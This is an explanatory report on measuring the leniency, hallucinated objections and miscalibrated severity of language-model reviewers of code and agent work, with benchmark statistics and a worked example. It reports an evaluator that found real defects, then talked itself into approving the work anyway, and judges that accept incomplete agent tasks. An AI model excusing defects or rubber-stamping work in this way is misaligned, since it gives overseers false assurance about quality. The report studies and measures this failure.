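# Leniency, hallucinated objections and miscalibrated severity in language-model reviewers

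## What a model reviewer returns and how it can be wrong

Code review is the practice in which someone other than the author reads a change to a program before the change joins the main copy. The reader looks for mistakes, asks for corrections, and in the end lets the change through or holds it back. Language models now do a good deal of this work, and developers also use them to check documents and the output of other AI agents. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, put the load of OpenAI's own reviewer at more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day in October 2025. (A pull request is a proposed change, posted so that others can inspect it.)

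The author is often a model too. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, use "closed-loop AI review" for pull requests with AI agents as both author and reviewer, and note that a human may also have read the change.

From here on, "reviewer" means a language model, with or without tools, that judges work it did not produce, and "artifact" means the work under review.

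### What goes in and what comes out

A reviewer needs at least a requirement and an artifact to check against it. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models a task description and a short Python function and asked for a yes or no answer on whether the function met the description. In a fuller version, the model also had to explain a "no" and write a corrected function. It could not run any code.

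Working reviewers usually get more. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK*, a guide for teams that want their own reviewer, gives the model the diff (the lines a change adds and removes), a page of instructions and read-only access to the whole repository. When Trębacz and colleagues let GPT-5 read the repository and run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than with the diff alone. An engineer at Anthropic gave an evaluator a browser tool, which it used to click through the finished application and check it against criteria set before coding began. One stage of the build had 27 criteria.

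A model reviewer can return findings (the problems it reports), a severity rating for each finding, and an overall verdict. In OpenAI's recipe, each finding has a title, an explanation, a confidence between 0 and 1, a priority from 0 (most serious) to 3, and the lines it refers to. The reviewer must also choose one of two verdicts, "patch is correct" or "patch is incorrect". The format doesn't tie the verdict to the findings, so a reviewer can list a priority-0 bug and still return "patch is correct".

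Some products return findings without a verdict. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation of a commercial service, describes a reviewer that tags each finding as Important, Nit or Pre-existing and neither approves nor blocks the change. A team that wants findings to block a merge has to write its own rule, for instance that any Important finding stops it.

In an agent loop, another model acts on the review. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team whose coding agents wrote every line of a product, about a million lines in five months. The agent that wrote a change responds to the reviewers' comments and revises the change until every agent reviewer approves it. Humans may read the change but do not have to. The Anthropic engineer's loop had a hard threshold for each criterion. If any score fell below its threshold, the whole stage failed and the evaluator's critique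 went back to the coding agent.

When a coding agent revises its work until a reviewer approves it, a false approval ends the loop with the defect still in the code, while a false rejection starts another round in which the agent may break correct code. The next round can reveal the damage if it brings new evidence. *Self-Refining Topology Optimization via an LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) presents an engineering-design system whose reviewer once suggested a correction that introduced a new error, which was exposed when the program's next run failed. That system had error messages from real runs, which a loop that relies only on the reviewer's opinion lacks.

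### Ten lines of code and six comments

A small example will serve for the rest of the subject. A shop wants a function that adds up its sales over a period. The requirement reads:

> Return the total amount of all sales from `first_day` through `last_day`, both days included. Days are whole numbers. If no sale falls in the period, return 0.

A coding agent submits this:

```python
def total_sales(sales, first_day, last_day):
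    """Add up the sales in a period."""
    total = 0
    for sale in sales:
        day = sale["day"]
        amount = sale["amount"]
        in_period = first_day <= day < last_day
        if in_period:
            total = total + amount
    return total
```

Line 7 has an off-by-one error. It tests `day < last_day` where the requirement calls for `day <= last_day`, so the function drops every sale made on the last day. With sales of 10, 20 and 30 on days 1, 2 and 3, a call for days 1 to 3 returns 30 instead of 60.

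Suppose that a reviewer returns six comments.

| No. | Comment | Reviewer's rating | Sorted by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Line 7 leaves out sales made on `last_day`. | critical | The real defect |
| 2 | With an empty list, `total` has no value and the function crashes. | major | Hallucinated objection |
| 3 | The function must raise an error when `first_day` is later than `last_day`. | major | Unstated requirement |
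| 4 | Line 9 would be shorter as `total += amount`. | minor | Nitpick |
| 5 | The name `in_period` serves a single line and could go. | minor | Nitpick |
| 6 | Totals may come out a little low for some periods. | minor | The real defect, with its severity set too low |

Running the code is enough to check comments 1 and 2. The code fails as comment 1 describes. For comment 2, a call with an empty list returns 0 because line 3 sets `total` before the loop.

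Comment 3 has to be checked against the requirement instead. It is right that the code raises no error, but it invents the demand for one. The requirement is to return 0 when a period contains no sale, and a period that runs backwards contains none. The shop might like the idea and change its requirement, but that would be a new request, not a fault in this function. Comment 3 is a hallucinated objection like comment 2, because such objections can assert either a fault or a requirement that does not exist. Jin and Chen, who sorted the reasons that models gave for rejecting correct code, have a category for each, "Imagined Runtime" and "Added Requirement".

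Comments 4 and 5 are true, but the issues they raise don't affect anyone's totals. Comment 6 describes the same defect as comment 1 from the user's side, but too vaguely to lead anyone to line 7. Its severity rating is also wrong, because always losing the last day of the month is a serious fault in a function whose only job is to produce a monthly report. Duplicates like 1 and 6 are likely when several agents read the same change in parallel, and Anthropic's service merges them before posting.

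### Two kinds of wrong verdict

A verdict can go wrong in two directions. A false approval passes an artifact with a defect that should have stopped it. A false rejection stops an artifact that meets its requirement. To count both, a tester needs flawed artifacts and sound ones, and Jin and Chen built their test that way, with a correct and a buggy version of every task. For GPT-4o on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, under the plain yes-or-no prompt, their error counts give this table (the other cells follow by subtraction):

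| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact meets its requirement | 121 | 43 false rejections | 164 |
| Artifact has a defect | 4 false approvals | 160 | 164 |

The false rejection rate is 43 out of 164, or 26.2%, and the false approval rate is 4 out of 164, or 2.4%. Overall accuracy is 86%, but that figure doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error. A reviewer with 23 false rejections and 24 false approvals would have the same accuracy and be much more dangerous as a gate. GPT-4o is an old model by now, and its numbers are here to illustrate the arithmetic.

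Leniency means a lasting tilt toward approval, so detecting it requires both the share of bad work approved and the share of good work rejected. On QuixBugs, another of Jin and Chen's test sets, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B approved 40% of the buggy programs but also rejected 40% of the correct ones, so it was a weak judge with no tilt. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, tested reviewers on patches (small code changes) meant to solve a reported issue. They found that structured but unchecked evidence raised both the share of defects caught and the share of good patches rejected, so measuring only the defects caught would have shown a gain.

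### Precision and recall

Two more measures are precision, the share of alarms that correspond to real defects, and recall, the share of real defects that raise an alarm. If each rejection in the table counts as an alarm, precision is 160 out of 203, or 79%, and recall is 160 out of 164, or 98%.

Precision depends on the share of artifacts that have a defect, which was half in that test. If only one in ten had a defect, the same two error rates would give a precision of about 29%, because there would be many more good artifacts to wrongly reject.

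Precision and recall matter most when a reviewer returns findings. A list of findings has no false rejection rate, because nobody can count the nonexistent faults that the reviewer did not report, so precision has to be used instead. Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, ran two Claude models on 50 real pull requests for which people had compiled 136 comments worth making. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported 172 findings, of which 56 matched those comments, a precision of 33% and a recall of 41%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 85 findings, of which 30 matched, so its precision was only slightly higher, at 35%, and its recall was about half as high, at 22%.

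The reviewer made six comments on `total_sales` and reported its one defect, so recall is 100%. Precision depends on the counting rule. Two of the six comments describe the defect, which gives 33%. Merging those two gives one in five, or 20%. Counting true but trivial comments as real findings gives four in six, or 67%. Kumar and colleagues match findings against a list of known problems, so a true nitpick that is missing from the list lowers the score. These counts don't measure whether anybody acted on a comment. A correct finding that developers see but don't act on is still an effective false positive.

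### The same words for opposite errors

Research papers use the statistical terms "false positive" and "false negative" in conflicting ways, because the meaning of both depends on what counts as a positive.

Jin and Chen treat correct code as the positive case, so their "false negative" means rejecting correct code and their "false positive" means accepting buggy code. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) also counts correct code that a model judged wrong as a false negative. *LogicGraph* (2026), a benchmark of logical proofs, uses "false positive" for an invalid proof that a judge accepted.

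Kumar and colleagues treat a defect as the positive case, which reverses the two terms. A false positive is then a finding that matches no known problem, and a false negative is a missed defect. *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (2025), on finding bugs at scale, uses the terms this way, as does *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), where the false-positive rate is the share of sound reasoning chains that a checker flags.

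Confusing the two conventions is easy and can reverse the meaning of a result. Jin and Chen report 2.44% false positives and 26.2% false negatives for GPT-4o, meaning that it rarely approved buggy code but rejected about a quarter of correct code. Under the other convention, the same figures would mean that it missed about a quarter of bugs and almost never raised a false alarm. To avoid this ambiguity, the rest of this report uses "false approval" and "false rejection", whatever terms a study uses.

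### Right verdict, wrong reason

Suppose the reviewer of `total_sales` had returned only comment 2, the imaginary crash, and had rejected the function. The verdict would be right, so a test that scores only verdicts would record a success. But in a review loop, the coding agent would add a check for empty lists and resubmit the function with the bug on line 7 still there.

So the verdict and the findings need separate scores, and a finding should count only if it gives the right reason. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), a study of judges that check whether a cited document is still in force, counts a fault as caught only if a finding identifies that document as replaced by a newer one. A judge that flags the same document for a "content error" gets no credit.

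Jin and Chen checked GPT-4o's explanations in cases where it had correctly rejected a buggy HumanEval function. The explanations matched the known bug type in 59.1% of cases and the known symptom in 98.2%. The symptom figure is not very informative, because "incorrect output" fits nearly any bug. The bug-type figure probably understates how often the explanations were correct. In the example the paper prints, a digit-counting loop stops when the number reaches 12 instead of continuing to 0. GPT-4o identified the faulty condition and gave the correct one, which would have been enough for a developer to fix the bug. The explanation was still counted as a mismatch because it described the bug as missing logic, while the label was "value misuse".

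Conversely, a reviewer can report a real defect and still be wrong to reject the patch. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) examined 27 rejections that Claude 5.5 models had issued against correct patches. Of these, 18 described a real defect that the project's official fix shares, 5 described a real defect outside what the issue asked for, and only 1 described a defect that does not occur. A false rejection therefore doesn't prove that the reviewer hallucinated its objection, and a patch labeled "correct" is sometimes only as good as the official fix.

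### Missing a defect and excusing it

A false approval happens either because the reviewer missed the defect or because it described the defect and passed the artifact anyway. The Anthropic engineer saw one evaluator do both. In early runs it found legitimate issues, then produced arguments that they were unimportant and approved the work. It also tested superficially, so it missed subtler bugs.

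*LogicGraph* gives a clear example of model reviewers missing an error. A proof drew its conclusion from two facts but omitted the rule connecting them. A formal checker rejected the step, but the language-model judges marked it valid, apparently because they filled in the missing rule themselves, as a reader who knows what the step should contain can easily do.

Reviewers may excuse defects just as often. Among reviews that passed a wrong patch, *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* counts 163 that named a specific functional concern, 106 that raised no concern and 21 that only hedged. The concern may not always have been the defect that made the patch wrong. The study also offers a more charitable reading, that the reviewer noticed the behavior and judged that the issue did not require it. That would be an error about the requirement, which a clearer requirement might prevent.

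The findings attached to a false approval help show what caused it. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* calls a reply to a faulty case a bare pass if it contains no findings. If a reviewer approves `total_sales` with a bare pass, it probably missed the bug on line 7. If it approves with comment 6 attached, it found the bug but rated it too low to prevent approval. An empty list is weaker evidence of a missed bug when a filter removes some findings before the reader sees them. OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* notes that the reviewer flags only issues of the two highest priorities, so a real bug rated one step too low would be absent from the review, just like a bug the reviewer never noticed.

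The two causes probably need different fixes. The Anthropic engineer read the evaluator's logs, looked for judgments that differed from the engineer's own, and rewrote the instructions. After several rounds, the grading seemed reasonable. The remaining problems were small layout faults, some awkward interactions, and bugs in deeply nested features that the evaluator had not tested thoroughly. This is one person's impression of one system, but it fits the idea that instructions can more easily stop a reviewer from excusing a bug than get the reviewer to look in the right place.

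## Building a test set and scoring a reviewer on it

To test a reviewer, a team collects artifacts with known defects, adds some clean ones, runs the reviewer on the whole set, matches its findings to the known defects and counts the results. Compiling the list of defects is the hard part, because nobody has a complete list for a real pull request and every way of making one favors certain kinds of defect.

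### Inserting defects on purpose

The easiest way to build a test set is to break working code. A script could change `<=` to `<` on line 7 of a correct `total_sales`, and the tester would know exactly what is wrong and where. Kumar and colleagues made 100 test cases this way, using eight code templates and 13 mutation operators, small programs that each introduce one kind of fault, such as an off-by-one error or a missing null check.

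Faults like these are probably too easy to find. The median change in the synthetic set was five lines long and contained one textbook bug. Kumar and colleagues also collected 50 merged bug fixes from eight open-source projects, with a median length of 117 lines. They scored the models on both sets with F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R) and is high only when both are high. Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of their five models, had an F1 of 0.847 on the synthetic cases and 0.066 on the real ones.

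The synthetic figure is roughly consistent with an earlier experiment, in which Haiku scored 0.862 on 100 synthetic cases. GPT-5.4 mini's score changed more, from 0.806 to 0.753, so a difference of a few points between runs means little.

The real figure is much less reliable. The defects were labeled by a program, not by hand, and it treated every block of code that a fix removed or changed as the location of a bug. If a fix also tidied other code, a reviewer that didn't flag that code was scored as missing a bug. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they don't mention reversing the fixes before showing them to the models. If they didn't, the models were looking for a bug in the change that removed it.

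The same paper contains a better estimate. On the other 50 real pull requests, which have comments compiled by people, Haiku had an F1 of 0.364. The drop from 0.85 to 0.36 is still large, at 57%, and part of it may come from the size of the changes. Another result is a reason to treat the paper's scoring with care. Pooling Haiku's findings with Sonnet's reportedly lowered recall from 29.3% to 22.6%, but extra findings cannot turn a caught problem into a missed one, so the matching or the counting must have changed.

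### Tracing historical bugs to their source

Old bug reports supply defects that programmers really made. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) built *CR-Bench-v2* from SWE-Bench, a collection of 2,294 issues from open-source Python projects, each with the patch that fixed it. They wanted the earlier pull request that introduced each bug, so a reviewer could see the change as it looked before anyone knew about the problem.

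To build their test set, Pereira and colleagues first have Claude Opus 4.5 discard issues that careful review could not have prevented. They then use `git blame` to find which commits last touched the lines that the patch modifies, and GitHub's records to link those commits to pull requests. They keep an issue only if this leads to exactly one pull request. Finally, Claude writes a short reference comment describing the bug and labels its category, impact and severity. This leaves 584 instances. The same steps reduce SWE-Bench Verified, a subset of 500 issues that people have checked, to 174.

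The first filter looks weaker than its description. Its prompt mentions careful review but defines a preventable bug as any incorrect behavior that an earlier change introduced. Someone reading the diff might have no way to see such a bug, which would cap every reviewer's score. Pereira and colleagues worry about the opposite error, that the filter throws out defects a person could have caught, and it could be making both errors.

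Tracing a bug with `git blame` can end at the wrong commit, because a commit that only reindented a line counts as the last to change it. Tracing also fails when a fix only adds a missing check, since it modifies no existing line, so bugs of omission are probably underrepresented in the test set.

Historical bugs also got past human reviewers. The pull requests behind the 174 verified instances averaged about 36 comments each, and all of them were merged with the defect. A reviewer's detection rate on such bugs therefore probably understates the share of ordinary mistakes it would catch. However, the fixes are public, and a model may have seen them in training, which could raise its detection rate.

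### Taking human comments as the truth

A tester can also use what human reviewers wrote at the time. Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, collected 350 merged pull requests with substantive comments from engineers and dropped those where AI tools had written more than 30% of the comments. Eight models, working from the diff and a short summary, detected between 21% and 31% of the issues that people had raised. (The paper's abstract puts the lower end at 15%, which doesn't match its own results.)

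A test set built from human review comments covers problems that people noticed and chose to write down, while one built from historical bugs covers problems they missed. A model could therefore do well on one and badly on the other.

Human comments also leave out a lot. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AACR-Bench*, extracted 391 issues from human comments on 200 pull requests. They then had six models review the same pull requests and asked 80 engineers to check the resulting 2,145 comments, with at least two engineers on each. The final list had 1,505 issues, so the human comments had covered only 26% of it. The longer list favors problems that models like these notice, and five of the six were later tested against it.

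When a pull request goes through several rounds of review, a comment that was right in the first round can be wrong in the third because the author has fixed the bug. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) accounts for this in its 2,269 review tasks by keeping a record of each defect. A model tracks which defects remain open from one round to the next, and people cross-check the result.

### What an incomplete list does to precision

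A perfect reviewer that reported all 1,505 issues on the longer list and nothing else would have a precision of 26% when scored against the 391 issues from human comments. The other 1,114 findings would be correct but would count as false alarms.

Precision is understated even more when the list of known defects has only one per pull request. The first version of the benchmark in *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) counted only comments about the known defect as correct. GPT-5.2, reading each change once, had a recall of 27.0% and a precision of 3.6%, which implies about 1,300 comments, or between seven and eight per pull request. Even if it had caught all 174 defects with that many comments, its precision would have been only about 13%. A model judge rated 83.6% of GPT-5.2's comments useful.

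*SWE-PRBench* sorts a reviewer's comments into three categories. A comment is confirmed if it matches a human comment, plausible if it is factually correct but matches no human comment, and fabricated if it makes a false claim or refers to code that isn't there. Only fabricated comments count as hallucinations. This is fairer than counting every unmatched comment as a hallucination, but somebody still has to decide whether an unmatched comment is correct.

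An incomplete list of issues doesn't explain every low score. In *AACR-Bench*, 80 engineers extended the list, but GPT-5.2 without any retrieved context still had a precision of 7%, with a recall of 47%. Some of the unmatched comments may be real issues that everyone overlooked, but it seems unlikely that most are.

### Adding clean artifacts

*Sphinx* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes 450 flawed changes for each of five programming languages, along with 50 bug-free ones to catch false rejections. The correct response to a bug-free change is "No comment".

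The flawed changes come from a model attempting the task behind a real pull request. The expected review comments come from comparing its attempt with the code that people merged. This produces mistakes that a coding model would plausibly make. But a difference from the merged code isn't always a defect, since a task can have more than one good solution.

The results need separate rates for flawed and clean cases because the overall score can hide false objections. That score gives 90% of the weight to flawed cases, each with a checklist of points that a good review should cover, and 10% to clean ones. A reviewer that covered every checklist point and also complained about every clean change would score 0.9 out of 1.

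For historical bugs, the fixed version of the code is a natural clean counterpart to the buggy version, as in Jin and Chen's paired test. However, an official fix can leave a defect in place.

### Running the reviewer and matching its findings

The reviewer should run with the prompt, tools and settings it will have in use. For a historical bug, it should see the repository as it stood when the change was proposed, without the later history, which contains the answer. The tester should also decide beforehand how to treat failed runs. In Kumar's *SWE-PRBench*, the scoring program couldn't read the format of 11 of Claude Haiku 4.5's reviews, so they scored zero. This didn't change any rankings, but it could have if the scores had been closer.

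Matching is harder because findings are free text. Kumar and colleagues first apply fixed rules, under which a finding matches if it names the right file, a compatible type of problem, and lines within five of the known location. These rules settle about 70% of cases. For the rest, a language model compares the finding with the known defect, and a partial match earns half a point. One harsh rule counts any finding in a file with no listed defect as false without anyone reading it.

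A model judge needs checking too. Kumar relabeled 30 of the judge's decisions in *SWE-PRBench* without seeing its labels and agreed with 25 of them, or 83%. Some agreement would happen by chance, so the paper reports Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance. The sample had ten comments for each of the three labels, so chance agreement was one in three, and kappa is (0.833 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.75. Two different model judges agreed less on 127 comments, with a kappa of 0.62. Thirty labels are also too few to estimate the 0.75 precisely.

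The matching rule can matter as much as the judge. Suppose the reviewer of `total_sales` had returned only comment 6, that totals may come out a little low for some periods. The main judge prompt in *CR-Bench-v2* accepts a comment that identifies the known issue or relates to it, so comment 6 would probably count as a catch. Companies that sell review tools often set a stricter rule. Greptile, for example, counts a bug as caught only if a comment on the specific line identifies the faulty code and explains its impact, so comment 6 would fail. Qodo's *AI Code Review Benchmarks* requires the right issue and the right location. Tenki's *benchmarking ai code reviewers* has a rule much like Greptile's but uses three model judges and requires at least two to agree.

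These companies also count different things. Greptile leaves false alarms out of its catch rate. In *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*, written for a competing company, Jai (2026) notes that Greptile's tool scored 82% in Greptile's own test and 45% when another vendor, Augment, tested it on the same five repositories. Augment had added to the list of issues to find, so both scores could be correct.

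### What CR-Bench-v2 found

Pereira and colleagues replaced precision with two measures. The Known-Defect Detection Rate is the share of instances in which at least one comment identifies the known defect. The Usefulness Rate is the share of all comments that either identify that defect or make some other valid point. A judge labels each comment as a bug hit, a valid suggestion or noise.

They ran nine systems on the 174 verified instances. Eight came from running each of four models in two ways, with a single pass over the diff and with Reflexion, a loop in which the model rereads its own review and looks for bugs it missed. The ninth was Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product whose inner workings Google does not disclose. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash served as judges, and the table gives the average across the three.

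| Reviewer | Known defects detected | Comments judged useful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, single pass | 28.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.2, Reflexion | 33.0% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, single pass | 23.4% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, Reflexion | 33.7% | 72.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B, single pass | 14.0% | 64.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B, Reflexion | 21.6% | 68.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, single pass | 7.1% | 53.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, Reflexion | 13.4% | 61.2% |
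| Gemini Code Assist | 8.1% | 78.0% |

The best systems detected about a third of the known defects, and Pereira and colleagues conclude that such reviewers should assist people rather than decide what gets merged. That advice seems sensible for these systems. But the eight reviewers whose design is known could not run code or open other files, and Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more when it could do both. The one-third figure is better read as a result for these models looking at a diff for bugs that people had already missed than as a limit on model reviewers in general.

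Gemini Code Assist found about 14 of the 174 defects, although 78% of its comments were useful. Missed defects don't lower the Usefulness Rate because they produce no comments. A reviewer that made one sound suggestion about naming in every pull request would score 100% for usefulness and zero for detection.

The three judges read the same comments and agreed that Reflexion improved detection for all four models, but they disagreed widely on how many comments were useful. For GPT-5-mini's single pass, GPT-5.4 rated 95.5% of the comments useful, Claude 74.8% and DeepSeek 36.6%. Their detection rates for the same reviews were much closer, between 21.3% and 25.9%. That makes sense, since judges can check detection against a known bug but have to apply their own standard for usefulness. Expert developers don't always agree on these labels either.

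The wording of the judge's prompt had a similar effect. The main prompt reserved the noise label for comments that were really annoying or unhelpful, which helps explain the high usefulness scores. With a stricter prompt, the usefulness score Claude gave GPT-5.2's single pass fell from 82% to 38%, while the detection rate barely moved. The usefulness score GPT-5.4 gave the same comments fell from 99% to 35% under a prompt meant to be lenient.

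Even the agreement on direction has limits. Claude ranked GPT-5.2 with Reflexion above GPT-5-mini with Reflexion, and the other two judges ranked them the other way round. In the first version of the benchmark, Reflexion made comments less useful, cutting GPT-5.2's score from 83.6% to 66.1%. In the second version, it made them more useful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a judge in both versions, and Pereira and colleagues don't explain the reversal. Detection rates are more trustworthy than usefulness rates here, and a comparison between reviewers is safest when the same judge scores both with the same prompt.

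### How uncertain a detection rate is

A detection rate comes from a sample of defects, and another sample would give a different rate. For a rate p measured on n items, the usual approximation to a 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

A rate of 33% on 174 items has a standard error of √(0.33 × 0.67 / 174), or about 0.036. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.07, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 40%. Pereira and colleagues got nearly the same interval by bootstrapping. They drew instances at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, recalculated the rate, and repeated this 1,000 times. Their interval for GPT-5.2 with Reflexion, judged by Claude, runs from 25.8% to 39.1%.

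A test with 50 items has a margin of about 13 points at the same rate, which is larger than most differences between competing tools. Halving the margin takes four times as many items, so reducing it from 7 points to 3.5 would take about 700 defects. The same calculation applies to the clean artifacts. With only 50 of them, a false rejection rate of 20% has a margin of about 11 points.

Two reviewers tested on the same items need a paired comparison, which uses only the items where they differ. If reviewer A catches 20 defects that B misses, and B catches 10 that A misses, A leads by 10 out of 174, or 5.7 points. The margin of error is about 6 points, so the lead could be luck. With Claude as judge, GPT-5.2 also gained 5.7 points from Reflexion, and the interval reached down to zero. GPT-5-mini's gain of 12.6 points with DeepSeek as judge was clearly above zero.

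The formula treats the items as independent draws from the work the reviewer will face. In the verified set, 63 of the 174 defects come from one project, the web framework Django, so the uncertainty about some other codebase is larger than 7 points. The interval also leaves out variation between runs, because Pereira and colleagues scored one fixed set of reviews per system. A team can measure this variation by running its reviewer several times on the same set.

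## Finding out whether a reviewer approves flawed work

A tester can detect leniency only by reporting how often a reviewer approves sound work separately from how often it rejects flawed work. Overall accuracy is especially misleading in ordinary use, where most work is sound and a reviewer that approves nearly everything is usually right.

Suppose a team has 1,000 changes, of which 900 are sound and 100 have a defect that should block approval. The team tests two reviewers on these changes and compares them with a baseline that approves everything.

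| | Sound changes approved | Flawed changes rejected | Accuracy | Flawed share of approved changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 873 of 900 (97%) | 25 of 100 (25%) | 89.8% | 7.9% |
| Reviewer B | 810 of 900 (90%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 89.0% | 2.4% |
| Rubber stamp | 900 of 900 (100%) | 0 of 100 (0%) | 90.0% | 10.0% |

The reviewer that approves everything has the highest accuracy. Reviewer A looks slightly better than reviewer B on accuracy, but it approves 75 flawed changes, compared with 20 for B. Reviewer B rejects 90 sound changes instead of 27, which may or may not be an acceptable tradeoff.

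Balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, is 61% for A, 85% for B and 50% for the rubber stamp. It doesn't depend on how many of the artifacts are flawed, but it doesn't show whether a reviewer is too lenient or too harsh, since a reviewer that rejects everything also scores 50%.

Other single scores have the same weakness. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* measures a judge's bias as its average verdict (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) minus the share of functions that pass their tests. By this measure, the judges overrated functions written by models and underrated those written by people. But the human functions were reference solutions that all passed, so their bias score could only be zero or negative, and the comparison doesn't show that the judges preferred model-written code.

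A random sample of ordinary work contains too few flawed artifacts to measure how often a reviewer approves them. With 75 flawed artifacts and a rejection rate of 25%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. A tester should include many more, then recompute the share of approved artifacts that are flawed, using the mix of flawed and sound work that the reviewer will see in use.

### Fourteen judges of programming feedback

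Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, measured the two rates on comments about 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. Fourteen language models commented on the programs, and each then labeled all 14 models' comments as valid or invalid. A comment was invalid if its suggestion was wrong or if it referred to code that the student hadn't written. People had labeled the comments from six of the models, which took about 200 hours for five of them.

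Most of the judges approved more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. Because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, a judge with exactly those rates would be about 91% accurate, and a judge that approved everything would be about 92.5% accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least lenient judge. It rejected the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but approved the fewest valid ones, 83.8%, so its accuracy is about 82%, lower than that of a judge that approved everything.

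The prompt may have added to the bias by presenting the comments as the work of a teaching assistant, although it also warned that they might be invalid. Jain and colleagues didn't test other descriptions of the source. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may differ for current models.

### Letting a few judges overrule the rest

A majority vote among several judges is still lenient if most of the judges are lenient. When Jain and colleagues took the majority label of the 14 judges, it rejected only 19.2% of the invalid comments. A minority veto, which marks a comment invalid if at least four of the 14 judges object, raised the rejection rate to 30.9% and still approved 95.5% of the valid comments.

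Requiring fewer than four objections would catch more invalid comments. But every judge approved about 26% of the invalid comments (a figure caption in the paper gives 29%), so even a rule that rejected a comment after one objection would miss those. That rule would also block many valid comments, because the 14 judges unanimously approved only 58% of them. Jain and colleagues used the human labels to help choose the threshold of four, and another task would need its own labels to set its threshold.

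The veto is also less affected by failed runs. The judges gave no usable label for 9.7% of the comments, often because they garbled the text or line number they had to copy. A missing label has the same effect as an objection under the majority rule, but the veto counts only explicit objections, so missing labels barely changed its result. Any team that combines several reviewers should decide how to treat failed runs rather than leave it to the software's default.

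### Correcting a measured approval rate

Sometimes a team only wants to know what share of its work is sound, for instance to compare two coding agents. In that case it can correct for a judge's leniency. Let *g* be the true share of sound artifacts, *a* the share of sound artifacts that the judge approves, and *r* the share of flawed ones that it rejects. The judge's overall approval rate P is then

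P = g × a + (1 − g) × (1 − r),

and solving for g gives

g = (P + r − 1) / (a + r − 1).

If a judge with a = 0.96 and r = 0.25 approves 93% of an agent's work, then g = 0.18 / 0.21, or about 86%. The agent's failure rate is therefore about 14%, twice the 7% of work that the judge rejects. But if r is really 0.20, g is about 81%. The denominator is small for a lenient judge, so a small error in r changes g a lot, and estimating r accurately takes many flawed artifacts.

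Jain and colleagues fitted this equation to all their judges and writers at once, estimating 42 unknowns from 196 approval rates, one for each judge-writer pair. A penalty kept the estimates close to the human labels, with the largest weight on the rate of rejecting invalid comments. Without any human labels, the estimated share of valid comments was off by as much as 15.8 points. With labels for one writer, the estimate was about as good as the minority veto, whose worst error was 2.8 points. With labels for five writers, the error fell to 1.2 points.

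The twofold improvement over the veto is probably overstated. Fitting on five of the six labeled writers leaves only one for testing, so the 1.2 points appear to be an average of six single errors, while the 2.8 points are the worst of six. The method also assumes that a judge is equally lenient toward every writer. It corrects only the total and doesn't identify which comments were invalid, so it doesn't help a reviewer that has to decide whether to approve a particular change.

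### Judging whether a computer task was finished

In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models as judges on records of computer-use agents, which operate websites and ordinary programs by clicking and typing. The judge received the task, a text log of the agent's reasoning and actions at each step, and the last five screenshots, and had to decide whether the agent had succeeded. It had no tools to check the result. Three people independently labeled each of the 1,019 records, and two senior reviewers settled the disagreements. The agents had failed in 57% of the records, so a judge that approved every record would be only 43% accurate.

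The table shows five of the judges. The last column covers a subset of 284 hard records, mostly ones on which the human labelers disagreed.

| Judge | Accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Failures rejected, hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 97.5% | 80.3% | 45.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 80.9% | 87.2% | 64.6% |
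| Doubao 2.0 Lite | 83.3% | 98.5% | 72.1% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 99.8% | 46.3% | 1.5% |

Haiku and Doubao differ by about one point in accuracy, but Doubao accepted 28% of the failed tasks and Haiku accepted 13%. Sun and colleagues describe a large cluster of lenient judges, a smaller cluster of strict ones that includes Haiku and GPT-5.2, and a few strong judges with balanced errors. Opus 4.8 had the best accuracy on the hard subset, 69.7%, but a judge that rejected everything would score about the same.

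Sun and colleagues also had a model sort the wrong verdicts by type, and people rechecked its labels. Accepting an incomplete task was the most common error for every judge, making up two-thirds of all errors and at least 48% of each judge's. False approvals outnumbered false rejections by three to one overall and by about two to one among the strongest judges. Because the set had more failures than successes, a judge equally likely to misjudge either would still have a ratio of 1.3 to one, so most of the imbalance is real leniency.

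Voting helped even less here than it did with programming feedback. A majority vote of the top three judges beat the best single judge by only about one point, because the judges tended to fail on the same records. For 99% of the records, at least one judge in the pool had the right answer, but a vote can't identify which one.

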